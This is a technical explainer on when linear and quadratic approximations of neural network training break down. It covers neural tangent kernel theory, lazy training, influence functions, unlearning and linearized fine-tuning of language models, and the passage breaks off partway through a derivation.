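# When Linear and Quadratic Approximations of Neural Network Training Fail

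## What the linear and quadratic approximations assume

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The largest networks have billions of weights and are expensive to train, so researchers look for ways to predict or change what a trained network does without retraining it. Many of these methods use an idea from calculus. Close to the network's current weights, its outputs change almost in proportion to small changes in the weights, and its error on the training data rises and falls almost like a parabola. A linear approximation keeps only the proportional part, while a quadratic approximation also keeps the curvature.

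Four families of methods use this idea. Influence functions estimate how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted for more or less. Approximate unlearning changes the weights to imitate a model that was never trained on certain data. Task arithmetic adds and subtracts the weight changes produced by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower task. Model editing rewrites part of one layer, a single stage of the network's computation, to change one fact the model reproduces. All four take much less computation than retraining, but they make different assumptions and fail in different ways.

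### Weights, loss and derivatives

θ denotes the full list of weights, and f(θ, x) denotes the network's output on an input x. An image classifier outputs a score for each category, and a language model outputs a score for each word or word fragment that could come next. The loss L is a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the training examples, usually averaged over all of them. Common choices are squared error and cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. Both are convex (bowl-shaped) as functions of the outputs, but usually not as functions of the weights.

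The gradient g of the loss has one entry for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, moves the weights a short way against the gradient, computes a new gradient and repeats. The Jacobian J is a table of the rates at which the network's outputs change with the weights, with a row for each output and a column for each weight. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives of the loss. It describes the loss's curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the weights move.

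Grosse, in *Taylor Approximations*, a chapter of lecture notes, points out that the Jacobian of an image classifier with millions of weights and 1,000 categories has billions of entries for a single image. The Hessian has one row and one column for each weight. Because these matrices are so large, software almost never stores them. Instead, it computes the product of the matrix with a chosen vector, which takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the network. Algorithms therefore have to work with these products rather than the full matrices.

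With these pieces the linear approximation of the output is

f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ

where θ₀ is the expansion point, usually the current weights, and Δ is the change made to them. Replacing the network by the right-hand side is linearization. The word "linear" refers to the weights only. The Jacobian differs from one input to the next, often in complicated ways, so a linearized network can still be a very nonlinear function of an image or a sentence. Nobody normally builds such a network for its own sake; Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes it as "a mathematical comparison system", useful because its training obeys equations with exact solutions.

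The quadratic approximation of the loss has one more term:

L(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ L(θ₀) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ

At a minimum of the loss, the gradient is zero, so only the curvature term remains. This makes minima convenient points to expand around, and several of the methods assume training has reached one.

### How large the error can be

Taylor's theorem, the result behind both formulas, also limits what they leave out. For a single output whose second derivatives exist, the error of the linear approximation satisfies

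|f(θ₀ + Δ) − f(θ₀) − JΔ| ≤ ½ M ‖Δ‖²

Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the update, the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes, and M is the largest second derivative of the output in any direction, at any point between the old weights and the new ones. Along the straight line from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ, the slope changes by at most Mt after a distance t, but the linear formula keeps using the initial slope. The error is therefore at most the area of a triangle with base ‖Δ‖ and height M‖Δ‖, which is the bound. Doubling an update doubles the predicted change but can quadruple the error.

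The quadratic approximation of the loss has an error of at most K‖Δ‖³/6, where K bounds how fast the Hessian changes across parameter space. *Optimal Parameter-Free Second-order Acceleration with Inexact Hessians under Generalized Smoothness* (2026) proves this and shows that the gradient predicted from the Hessian is wrong by at most K‖Δ‖²/2. The second bound matters for methods that jump to a predicted minimum, because it limits how large the true gradient can be at the point where they predict it to be zero.

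M measures the curvature of the network's output, whereas the Hessian defined above measures the curvature of the loss. A network that is linear in its weights still has a curved loss. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) emphasizes this distinction and a related one about distance. An update can be long even if every weight barely moves. For example, a million weights that each move by 0.001 make an update of length 1. In the simple wide networks that the paper analyses, each weight moves less as the width grows, but the length of the whole update does not shrink. These networks come to behave like their linearizations (the "kernel regime") because M shrinks.

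The bound gives the worst-case error, which is seldom a good estimate of the actual error. An error that is small relative to the output can also still change the prediction. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), which studies the late jump from memorizing to generalizing that some networks show in training, uses the bound to justify a linearization. It estimates the neglected curvature at 1–2% of output scores of around 10,000 and treats this as small compared with the median margin of about 800, where the margin is the lead in score that decides a prediction. But 1–2% of 10,000 is 100 to 200, which is an eighth to a quarter of that margin. An error of this size would probably leave most predictions unchanged but might change those with thin margins.

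The theorem also does not apply to some networks. The common ReLU activation function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, has a kink at zero and no second derivative there. Linearization still works away from the kinks, as Grosse notes, but software returns 0 for the second derivative of a ReLU, which may describe the surrounding loss poorly. An update that moves many units across their kinks can therefore cause an error that no second derivative at the starting point would reveal.

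### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is f = w₁·w₂, a two-layer network with one weight per layer, no activation function and an input that always equals 1. Both weights start at 1, so the output and its derivative with respect to each weight also start at 1.

If we add 0.01 to both weights, the linear approximation predicts a rise of 0.02. The true rise is 1.01² − 1 = 0.0201, so the error is about 0.5% of the true change. If we add 0.1, the prediction is 0.2 and the true rise is 0.21, an error of about 5%. If we add 1, the prediction is 2 and the true rise is 3, an error of 33%. In each case, the absolute error is the square of the number added to each weight. This equals the bound, since M is 1 and the squared length of the update is twice that square.

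The error of the linear approximation depends on the direction of the update as well as its size. If only w₁ changes, the linear formula is exact however large the change. If w₁ rises by some amount and w₂ falls by the same amount, the formula predicts no change, but the output falls by the square of that amount. The approximation therefore misses the whole effect, even when the update is tiny. Real networks have the same structure with many more weights. Later layers multiply what earlier layers produce, so the output depends on products of weights from different layers, and depth alone makes a network nonlinear in its weights.

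Errors also build up over repeated updates. Suppose that ten updates each add 0.1 to both weights, so that the weights end at 2 and the output at 4. If we keep the original gradient throughout, the predicted output rises by 0.2 per update and ends at 3. If we recompute the gradient before each update, the predicted rises are 0.2, 0.22, 0.24 and so on, and the output ends at 3.9. Recomputing therefore removes nine-tenths of the error. The remaining 0.1 comes from an error of 0.01 in each update, and only smaller updates or a higher-order formula would remove it.

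### The Gauss-Newton matrix and damping

In the same network, a step based on the quadratic approximation of the loss can increase the true loss. Let the loss be half the squared difference between the output and a target of 2. At the starting weights, the loss is 0.5 and its gradient g is −1 for each weight. A Newton step moves the weights by −H⁻¹g to the minimum of the local quadratic. The Hessian H is the identity matrix here, so the step adds 1 to each weight. The quadratic predicts a loss of −0.5 at the new weights, even though a squared error cannot be negative. The true output there is 4 and the true loss is 2, four times the loss before the step.

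With a target of 5, the quadratic approximation does worse. The loss now curves downward in the direction where both weights increase together, so the local quadratic has no minimum. The Newton formula still produces a step, but that step moves both weights to −1, where the output is again 1 and the loss is unchanged.

A common remedy starts from a decomposition of the Hessian. For one training example,

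H = JᵀH_out J + (a sum over the outputs of the loss's slope in each output times that output's second derivatives)

where H_out is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Dropping the sum leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix, G = JᵀH_out J. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, derive the same matrix another way: linearize the network but leave the loss function as it is, then take the Hessian of the combination. The Gauss-Newton matrix is thus a linear approximation of the network inside a quadratic approximation of the loss. It has no negative curvature as long as the loss is convex in the outputs, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) shows that it equals the true Hessian when the network is linear in its weights.

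The dropped sum also vanishes if every training example has reached its own lowest possible loss, because the slopes are then zero. Grosse observes that a network too small to fit its training set cannot reach this point, so its Gauss-Newton matrix is inexact even at the best available weights. The perfect-fit argument therefore does not apply to a language model that gives the actual next words of its training text a probability well below one.

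In the two-weight network with a target of 2, the shortest Gauss-Newton step adds 0.5 to each weight. The linearized output is then exactly 2, the true output is 2.25, and the loss falls to about 0.03. The word "shortest" is needed because G has zero curvature in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls by the same amount, so G has no inverse and infinitely many steps reach the same minimum. Large networks have many such flat directions.

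Damping deals with them by adding a small multiple λ of the identity matrix before inverting. In Grosse's example of a small linear autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs it, the loss has a curvature of about 1.36 when all the weights grow together and about 0.0004 when the internal code rotates. Inverting these curvatures multiplies a gradient by about 0.7 in the steep direction and about 2,400 in the flat one. Setting λ to 0.001 barely changes the first factor but cuts the second to about 700, so even light damping can change the answer by a factor of three in the flattest directions.

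Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the current weights, so it changes the problem being solved as well as helping numerically. In the two-weight network, λ = 1 shortens the Gauss-Newton step from 0.5 to one-third in each weight. The shorter step reduces the gap between the linear prediction and the true output from 0.25 to 0.11, but the linear prediction is now 1.67, short of the target of 2.

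### What each of the four methods assumes

The methods apply linear and quadratic approximations to different quantities, and the variable that has to stay small differs too.

| Method | What it treats as linear or quadratic | In which variable |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | The trained weights, and through them the outputs, as linear | The weight given to a training example in the loss |
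| Approximate unlearning by a Newton step | The loss on the remaining data, near its minimum, as quadratic | The network's weights |
| Task arithmetic | The change in outputs as linear, so that separate changes add up | The weight changes from fine-tuning |
| Model editing (locate-then-edit) | The edited layer's output as linear, which is exact; the response of later layers as small or predictable | The edited layer's weight matrix; the output it passes on |

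Influence functions assume a small change in the weights on training examples. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) treats removing one example out of N as reducing its weight by 1/N. The method estimates the effect by extending a straight line from zero change to that point. Removing one example among millions is a tiny change, but removing a tenth of the data is not. The slope of the line depends on the curvature of the loss, so difficulties with the Hessian also affect influence functions.

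Unlearning by a Newton step assumes that the loss is quadratic in the weights. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) start at the minimum of the loss on all the data, remove an example from the loss, and take a Newton step to the estimated new minimum. The step is exact for least-squares regression, because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, its accuracy depends on how much the curvature changes along the step.

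Task arithmetic usually involves no derivatives. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the original ones, and it is added to or subtracted from another model's weights. Linearity would explain why the effects of two task vectors Δ₁ and Δ₂ add up, since J(Δ₁ + Δ₂) = JΔ₁ + JΔ₂. But even then, the term JΔ₂ can still disturb the outputs on the first task. A useful combination of models needs effects that are close to additive and barely interfere with each other.

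Model editing has the most favourable starting point because a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix is exactly linear in that matrix. A closed-form formula can therefore make the layer produce a chosen output for a chosen input, with no Taylor error at that stage. The risk is that the altered matrix also acts on inputs unrelated to the edited fact, and the formula for one layer cannot control how later layers respond to the altered signals.

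### Three kinds of failure

A poor prediction from any of these methods can have three quite different causes, and the remedies have little in common.

**The update is too large.** The derivative is correct, but the change is large enough that the neglected curvature matters. The approximation fails this way when 1 is added to both weights in the two-weight network. A sign of this failure is that the relative error usually shrinks with the update, so an update a tenth as large has roughly a tenth of the relative error. The remedy is a smaller step or a more detailed approximation.

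**The derivative is wrong, or it describes a different change from the one of interest.** Suppose a fast procedure overlooks w₂ and reports a derivative of zero for it. The predicted change is then about half the true one, whether both weights rise by 0.1 or by a millionth. Crude approximations of the Hessian can produce errors like this in large networks. A derivative can also be accurate but describe a different training procedure from the one users care about. An influence function with damping describes a model that continues training from its current weights and stays near them, whereas users often want to know what training from scratch would have given. Bae and colleagues traced most of the disagreement between influence functions and actual retraining to such mismatches, and only a small part to linearization. This kind of failure isn't caused by nonlinearity, and it would remain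 in a network that was perfectly linear in its weights if, for instance, many different weight settings fitted the data equally well and the starting point determined which of them training reached.

**The weights have moved away from the expansion point.** Each update is small, but the derivative was computed before earlier updates changed the weights, and it is no longer correct. This is why the calculation ended at 3 when the true value was 4. Recomputing the derivative helps a lot, but the remaining errors still accumulate. Guo and colleagues recompute the Hessian for every deletion, and their worst-case bound on the leftover gradient still grows in proportion to the number of deletions.

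In practice, an approximation can fail for more than one reason. An experimenter who removes thousands of examples at once, using an approximate Hessian and heavy damping, may get errors from both the large update and the inaccurate derivative. A single accuracy figure will not separate these causes. Varying one factor at a time separates them better: the size of the update, the quality of the derivative, or how often the derivative is recomputed.

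Researchers have gathered several kinds of evidence on where these failures begin. Proofs give conditions under which a network must stay close to its linearization. Fine-tuning experiments compare a real model with a linear copy of it, and researchers also measure how fast gradients and curvature change during ordinary training. The most direct check on influence functions and unlearning is to retrain from scratch without the chosen data and compare the results, but this takes the most compute of all these checks, so it is hardest to do on the largest models. Task arithmetic takes less compute to test, since anyone with the fine-tuned models can add their weight changes and measure the result. Researchers can test model editing by applying thousands of edits in a row until something fails.

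## What has been proved about when linearization holds

Most proofs about linearization track a single quantity, the neural tangent kernel (NTK). For a network with one output, the NTK of two inputs x and x′ is the inner product of the output's gradients on them:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(θ, x) · ∇f(θ, x′)

If the two gradients point the same way, a training step that raises the output on x also raises it on x′. If they are perpendicular, a small step on x leaves the output on x′ almost unchanged. The two-weight network f = w₁·w₂ has only one input, and its kernel is w₁² + w₂², which equals 2 at the starting weights.

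A linearized network has a fixed gradient for each input, so its kernel never changes. Conversely, as Liu and colleagues point out, a network whose kernel is the same at every weight setting must be linear in its weights. One can therefore prove that a network behaves linearly by showing that its kernel stays nearly constant over the region that training passes through.

### From a constant kernel to kernel regression

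Kernel regression, a classical method, predicts the value at a new input from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. Zhao derives its link with gradient descent, assuming that the loss is half the squared error and that the steps are so small that training can be treated as continuous in time t. Let f be the list of the network's outputs on N training examples, y the list of targets and J the Jacobian on those examples.

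1. Gradient descent moves the weights at the rate dθ/dt = −Jᵀ(f − y).
2. The outputs therefore change at the rate df/dt = J(dθ/dt) = −JJᵀ(f − y).
3. JJᵀ is the N × N table of kernel values between training examples, written K from here on, so df/dt = −K(f − y). This holds for any differentiable network, however nonlinear, but K usually changes as the weights move.
4. If K is constant, the equation has an exact solution, f(t) − y = e^(−Kt)(f(0) − y). The error splits into independent parts, one for each eigenvector of K, and a part with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt).
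5. The output on a new input x changes at the rate −k(x)ᵀ(f − y), where k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the training examples. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives a final output of f₀(x) + k(x)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), where f₀ denotes the outputs before training.

The last expression is kernel regression on the errors of the untrained network, and it requires K to be invertible. With a single training example, if a new input's kernel value with that example is half the example's kernel value with itself, the prediction for the new input changes half as much as the prediction for the example.

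In this regime, we can compute exactly what a removed example contributed, without retraining, by deleting its row and column from K and evaluating the expression again. This is why a constant kernel would be convenient for influence functions and unlearning.

### Why width helps

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced the kernel and proved that, in fully connected networks with random initial weights, the kernel at initialization approaches a fixed function as the hidden layers become infinitely wide. This function depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that, in this limit, the kernel stays constant over any bounded training time, as long as the total training signal stays bounded too. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed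 that such networks follow their first-order Taylor expansion around the initial weights during training. Their theory is exact only at infinite width, but they report close agreement in finite networks of practical size, across several architectures, optimizers and losses.

Liu and colleagues show where the linearity comes from with a network that has one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

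The output weights vᵢ are fixed at 1 or −1, σ is a smooth activation function, and training changes only the wᵢ. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m. Each of these m derivatives is of order 1/√m, so the length of the gradient does not depend on the width m. The second derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m, and the mixed second derivatives are zero because each weight feeds only its own unit. The curvature M is therefore the largest of the second derivatives in absolute value, and it shrinks as 1/√m.

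The length of the whole update Δ stays of order 1 as the width m grows, so the Taylor bound ½M‖Δ‖² also shrinks as 1/√m. Making the bound ten times smaller therefore takes a network 100 times wider. Liu and colleagues prove the same rate, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, with m as the width of the narrowest hidden layer.

Their result fails if the output passes through a nonlinear function such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. They trained networks of 30 to a million units on 60 synthetic points and computed two kernels from the same weights. The kernel of the raw scores changed less in wider networks, but the kernel of the softmax probabilities changed substantially at every width. Any claim that a classifier or language model is nearly linear should therefore specify whether it concerns scores or probabilities. A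 narrow layer inside an otherwise wide network also prevents the kernel from becoming constant as the width grows.

Proofs for finite networks must also deal with a circular dependence, which Zhao describes. The loss falls quickly if the kernel's eigenvalues stay well above zero, the eigenvalues stay there if the weights remain near their starting point, and the weights remain near it if the loss falls quickly. The proofs assume stability for some stretch of training, show that the weights then move less than the assumption allowed, and conclude that stability lasts to the end of training. This limits the length of the update to at most (√μ_max / μ_min) times the initial error, where μ_max and μ_min bound the kernel's eigenvalues from above and below, so the guarantee is weak if the smallest eigenvalue is tiny.

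### Linear behavior at any width

*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that multiplying a smooth model's output by a large constant α makes training nearly linear even if the model is not wide, provided the output starts close to zero. The paper calls this lazy training because the weights hardly move.

The two-weight network shows the effect. Both weights start at 1, and subtracting the initial output makes the scaled output α(w₁w₂ − 1), which starts at zero. If the target is 1, training increases both weights equally until w₁w₂ = 1 + 1/α. Without its constant factor of α², the kernel rises from 2 to 2 + 2/α, a relative change of 1/α. It doubles when α is 1 but changes by only 1% when α is 100. Under the linear approximation, adding 1/(2α) to each weight reaches the target. The true output there is 1 + 1/(4α), so this error also shrinks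 in proportion to 1/α, even though the network has only two weights.

The output has to start near zero. Without the subtraction, the output αw₁w₂ starts at α. If α is 100 and the target is 1, both weights have to fall from 1 to 0.1, and the kernel loses 99% of its value.

For squared error, Chizat and colleagues summarize the condition in one number:

κ = (initial error) × (size of the second derivatives) / (size of the first derivatives)²

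κ comes from comparing how much one gradient step reduces the loss with how much it changes the Jacobian. When κ is far below 1, the loss can fall a long way before the Jacobian changes noticeably. In the two-weight example, κ is 1/(2α).

The same calculation shows that width alone does not guarantee linearity. In a two-layer network with m units, κ shrinks as the width grows if the sum of the units is multiplied by 1/√m, but the bound on κ does not shrink if the factor is 1/m. With the 1/m factor, the network approaches a different infinite-width limit, in which the units still change and learn during training.

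Liu and colleagues argue that scaling does not explain the original NTK result. Scaling up the output is equivalent to shrinking the targets, which makes the initial error small. The networks in the NTK proofs instead start with errors of ordinary size and have small second derivatives. Small initial errors and small second derivatives both lower κ, so the dispute concerns which one explains why linearization holds for wide networks rather than the mathematics.

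Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy networks perform well on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A widened version of the image classifier VGG-11 reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% with α set to ten million. A widened ResNet fell from 91.0% to 56.7%. The lazy networks correctly classified only 61% and 55% of their training images. Chizat and colleagues attribute poor training accuracy in the lazy regime to badly conditioned kernels, in which some eigenvalues are so small that the corresponding parts of the error barely shrink. The gap in test accuracy therefore reflects slow optimization as well as the loss of feature learning. It still suggests that networks that perform well after training from scratch are usually far from the lazy regime.

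### Transformers that start from pretrained weights

These results assume that training starts from random weights, whereas fine-tuning and task arithmetic start from a pretrained model. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization* (Sun and Raskutti, 2026) extends the theory to pretrained transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Sun and Raskutti prove that the fine-tuned model differs from its linearization around the pretrained weights by order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the width. The kernel drifts by order 1/√n during fine-tuning.

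The theorem covers regression with squared error and gradient descent with a learning rate of order 1/n. It assumes that attention scores are divided by the width, whereas standard transformers divide them by the square root of the width. It also assumes that the infinite-width kernel on the fine-tuning data is invertible and that n is "sufficiently large", without specifying how large.

The proof's most restrictive condition is that the pretrained weights must lie within C/√n of the random weights where pretraining began, where n is the model's width and C is a constant. In this paper's convention, a typical weight starts at about 1/√n, so an n × n weight matrix has a length of about √n. Pretraining can then change the matrix by only about C/n of its length, or C/2,000 at a width of 2,000. Sun and Raskutti derive this closeness by assuming that pretraining also meets the conditions for lazy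 training. An earlier analysis by Malladi and colleagues (2023) did not need that assumption, but it required the new task to be so close to pretraining that the model's gradient on the new task vanishes as the width grows.

Language models acquire most of their abilities during pretraining, so it would be surprising if their weights had stayed this close to their random initial values. The theorem applies to fine-tuning after lazy pretraining, which may not describe any deployed language model.

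Sun and Raskutti used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 1.3 billion weights, to test a prediction that tasks need fewer training examples if the kernel's eigenvalues fall off faster. The order of the tasks matched the prediction among three regression tasks and among three classification tasks, although the fitted rates were close together (0.60, 0.58 and 0.54 for regression). The test used only the kernel before fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence that the kernel stayed constant during fine-tuning.

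### Attention without softmax

*Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Its "linearized attention" is attention without the softmax, not a network linearized in its weights.

In their model, X is a table with one row for each of the N training examples. The attention step replaces X with XXᵀX, so that each example becomes a sum of all the training examples, weighted by their inner products with it. This step has no trainable weights. A two-layer ReLU network of width m then classifies the results. The argument has four steps:

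1. Let G = XXᵀ be the table of inner products between examples. After the attention step, the table becomes G³.
2. Cubing G cubes its eigenvalues. If c is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, known as the condition number, then it rises from c to c³.
3. A network of finite width averages over m random units, so its kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by an amount of order √(N log N / m) times the cube of G's largest eigenvalue.
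4. For that difference to be small beside the smallest eigenvalue, m must exceed roughly c⁶ N log N.

The measured value of c is about 1,200 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about 8,700 on CIFAR-10. These values require widths above 10²⁴ and 10²⁹, respectively. GPT-3, by comparison, has a width of 12,288.

The argument is weaker than the title suggests. Step 3, as the main text presents it, rests on the matrix Bernstein inequality, which gives an upper bound on the difference between the two kernels. Such a bound can show that a certain width is enough, but not that smaller widths fail. For comparison, the paper gives a width threshold of order c² N log N for the same ReLU network without attention, or about 10¹² for MNIST and 4 × 10¹³ for CIFAR-10. Those widths are also impossible in practice, yet the paper presents the plain network as one that does converge.

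The authors also measured the distance between the predictions of trained networks and those of the infinite-width kernel:

| Data | Network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Without attention | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST | With attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Without attention | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | With attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

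The distance fell with width in the plain networks, but in the networks with attention it was larger at the greatest width than at 16 units, which supports the claim that the two behave differently. On CIFAR-10, however, the widest attention network was still much closer to its kernel limit than the widest plain network. The measurements also do not test the theorem directly, because they were taken after 500 passes of training, while the theorem concerns the kernel at the start of training.

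### Influence malleability

Minoza and colleagues connect this result to influence functions through a measure they call influence malleability. They take the 10% of training examples with the most helpful influence on a test prediction, alter the images by up to 0.03 per pixel in a direction chosen to disturb the network, and measure the share of influences that change sign. With ten classes, 28.9% changed sign on MNIST with attention and 3.3% without it. On CIFAR-10, 19.1% changed sign with attention and 3.1% without it.

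The gap disappeared on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where 14.0% of the influences flipped with attention and 15.5% without. The paper attributes this to the lower condition number of the two-class images. Training the plain MNIST network on adversarially altered images raised its flip rate from 3.3% to 43.4%, so networks without attention can also have high flip rates. All these influences were computed from a formula based on the finite network's kernel, not by retraining. The flip rate therefore measures how stable the estimates are, and an estimate can be unstable because the true influence is itself unstable.

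The paper infers that TRAK, DataInf and EK-FAC, three fast ways to compute influence scores for large models, lack theoretical support on transformers because these methods assume a network near the kernel regime. It advises users to check the condition number of their data, combine scores from several saved versions of the model, and recompute rankings periodically.

The advice is sensible, but the inference does not follow from the theorem. Influence methods take gradients of the actual network, usually at its trained weights, so they need its outputs to be nearly linear around those weights, but its kernel need not match the infinite-width one. For example, a narrow network with a frozen random hidden layer and trainable output weights is exactly linear in those weights, so its kernel never changes. That kernel can still be far from the infinite-width limit because it averages over only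 a few units.

### Whether the two 2026 results conflict

The two theorems are compatible. Sun and Raskutti prove that the linearization error vanishes as the width grows, but they don't calculate how much width is enough. Minoza and colleagues accept that the kernel converges at infinite width but argue that the necessary width is too large to reach in practice. Both results depend on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. Sun and Raskutti assume that it is above zero and absorb its size into their unspecified constants, whereas Minoza and colleagues try to estimate how much width is needed when it is very small.

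The models also differ greatly. Sun and Raskutti study trainable softmax attention between positions in a text, in a network that starts from lazily pretrained weights. Minoza and colleagues study a fixed operation across the whole training set, followed by a small network with random weights. They argue that their bound extends to attention with trainable weights, but softmax attention behaved differently in their experiments. It gave almost the same features for every example, and this, rather than useful linear behavior, brought the distance to the kernel limit close to zero. Neither theorem therefore gives a width at which an ordinary pretrained transformer becomes linear.

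### What the proofs leave open for a given model

These theorems give sufficient conditions, so a network that violates them may still behave linearly. Chizat and colleagues note that lazy training can occur even when κ is large. Successful training doesn't show that a network behaves linearly either. Liu and colleagues prove that some wide networks with a nonlinear output fit their data exponentially fast while their kernels change substantially. Whether a particular model behaves linearly can be determined only by measuring its kernel or comparing the model with its linear copy.

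Many of the strongest results also assume squared error, which has fixed targets for the network's outputs. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, which keeps falling as score differences grow, even after every training answer is correct. A bound that holds for a limited training time may therefore not cover the whole run.

The proofs also assume continuous time or a learning rate below a limit set by the kernel's eigenvalues. In a linear model, each step of size η multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ by 1 − ημ, so the error grows if η exceeds 2/μ. The two-weight network starts with a kernel of 2, so its limit is 1. With a target of 0.5 and a step size of 1.1, the linear copy diverges, with its error growing by a fifth at every step and its output reaching 1.54 after four steps. The real network converges, and its output is 0.501 after the same four steps.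 Its kernel has fallen to about 1 by then, which makes the step size stable.

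## Fine-tuned language models compared with their linear copies

Researchers test linearization on a pretrained language model by comparing the model with a linear copy, its linearization around the pretrained weights θ₀. Fine-tuning recomputes the real model's Jacobian at every step, whereas the copy keeps the Jacobian from θ₀. If fine-tuning is nearly linear, the two should end with nearly the same outputs.

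Researchers can compare a fine-tuned model with its linear copy in two ways, which can give different results. One is to put the real model's fine-tuned weights into the linear formula, which measures the Taylor error directly. The other is to train the copy on the same data, by gradient descent or kernel regression, so that it reaches its own weights.

Suppose the two-weight network f = w₁·w₂ starts with both weights at 1 and has to learn an output of 2. Training moves both weights to about 1.41. At those weights the linear formula gives 1.83, so it misses 17% of the change. But a linear copy trained separately adds 0.5 to each weight and outputs exactly 2, matching the real network even though that network's kernel doubled from 2 to 4 during training. A match with a trained linear copy therefore shows that the starting gradients were good enough for the task, but not that the real model's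 gradients stayed the same.

### Few-shot tasks with and without a prompt

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) made both comparisons in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a 125-million-weight language model trained to fill in missing words, on 14 classification tasks. For each task, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64.

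The usual kernel describes plain gradient descent, but most people fine-tune language models with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. Early in training, Adam moves every weight by roughly the same amount, so only the sign of each gradient entry matters. Malladi and colleagues therefore derived a second kernel, ∇f(x) · sign(∇f(x′)), and tested both optimizers.

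Fine-tuning on a task counts as kernel behavior if it meets three criteria. First, the kernel must solve the task, meaning that kernel regression reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. Second, linearization must hold, meaning that the linear formula, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least 50% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Third, the kernel must stay fixed, meaning that the average relative distance between its entries before and after fine-tuning is below 2. The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, but only 8 met all three criteria.

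The accuracies below are averages for plain gradient descent with 64 examples per class:

| Task | What the model has to decide | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| CR | Whether a product review is positive | 94.3% | 93.7% |
| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 72.8% | 67.3% |
| MNLI | Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 68.7% | 60.4% |
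| TREC | What type of question someone is asking | 93.2% | 77.8% |

The two counts differ because kernel regression can reach accuracy similar to fine-tuning's even when fine-tuning is not linear. On QNLI, it reached 92% of the fine-tuned accuracy, enough to pass, but the linear formula recovered less than half of the improvement in each of the five runs. The kernel also solved AG News, a task of sorting news by topic, although fine-tuning with Adam was not linear there. Malladi and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate would have solved the task linearly, but that their search for the best accuracy picked a larger one.

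The criteria are lenient. Malladi and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying measurements. The two-weight network above would pass all three criteria if output replaced accuracy, because the formula recovers 83% of the change and a doubled kernel is within the limit. Almost every task, including MNLI and QNLI, also met the fixed-kernel criterion, so it did little to separate linear from nonlinear fine-tuning.

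Prompts greatly narrowed the gap between kernel regression and fine-tuning on some tasks. In the prompted version of a task, the text ends with a phrase such as "It was" followed by a blank, and the model compares the scores of words like "great" and "terrible". The standard version has no such phrase and uses a newly trained output layer instead. On tasks where kernel regression trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, it trailed by up to 16 points without one. This agrees with the paper's theory that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model needs to change only slightly.

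Five tasks consistently failed to show kernel behavior: TREC, MNLI, QNLI, SNLI (similar to MNLI) and MPQA, which asks whether a short phrase is positive. Malladi and colleagues blame the prompts. The TREC prompt was just a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which is ungrammatical. But some of the evidence goes against this explanation. The pretrained model was already well above chance on MNLI and SNLI, so the theory would predict little change during fine-tuning, yet the kernel could not solve them. The pretrained model was near chance on QNLI, which the kernel could solve. Malladi and colleagues call the behavior of these tasks anomalous.

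### A penalty that keeps the weights close

*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2025) tries to make fine-tuning more reliably linear by adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which pulls the weights θ toward their pretrained values θ₀. A larger λ strengthens the pull, and ordinary fine-tuning has λ = 0.

Their first bound limits how far the weights can move. Let E be the length of the vector of errors on the training set before fine-tuning, and let A bound how fast the outputs change with the weights. For a loss equal to the sum of squared errors, the argument goes as follows:

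1. The training error never rises above E, so the gradient of the loss is never longer than 2AE.
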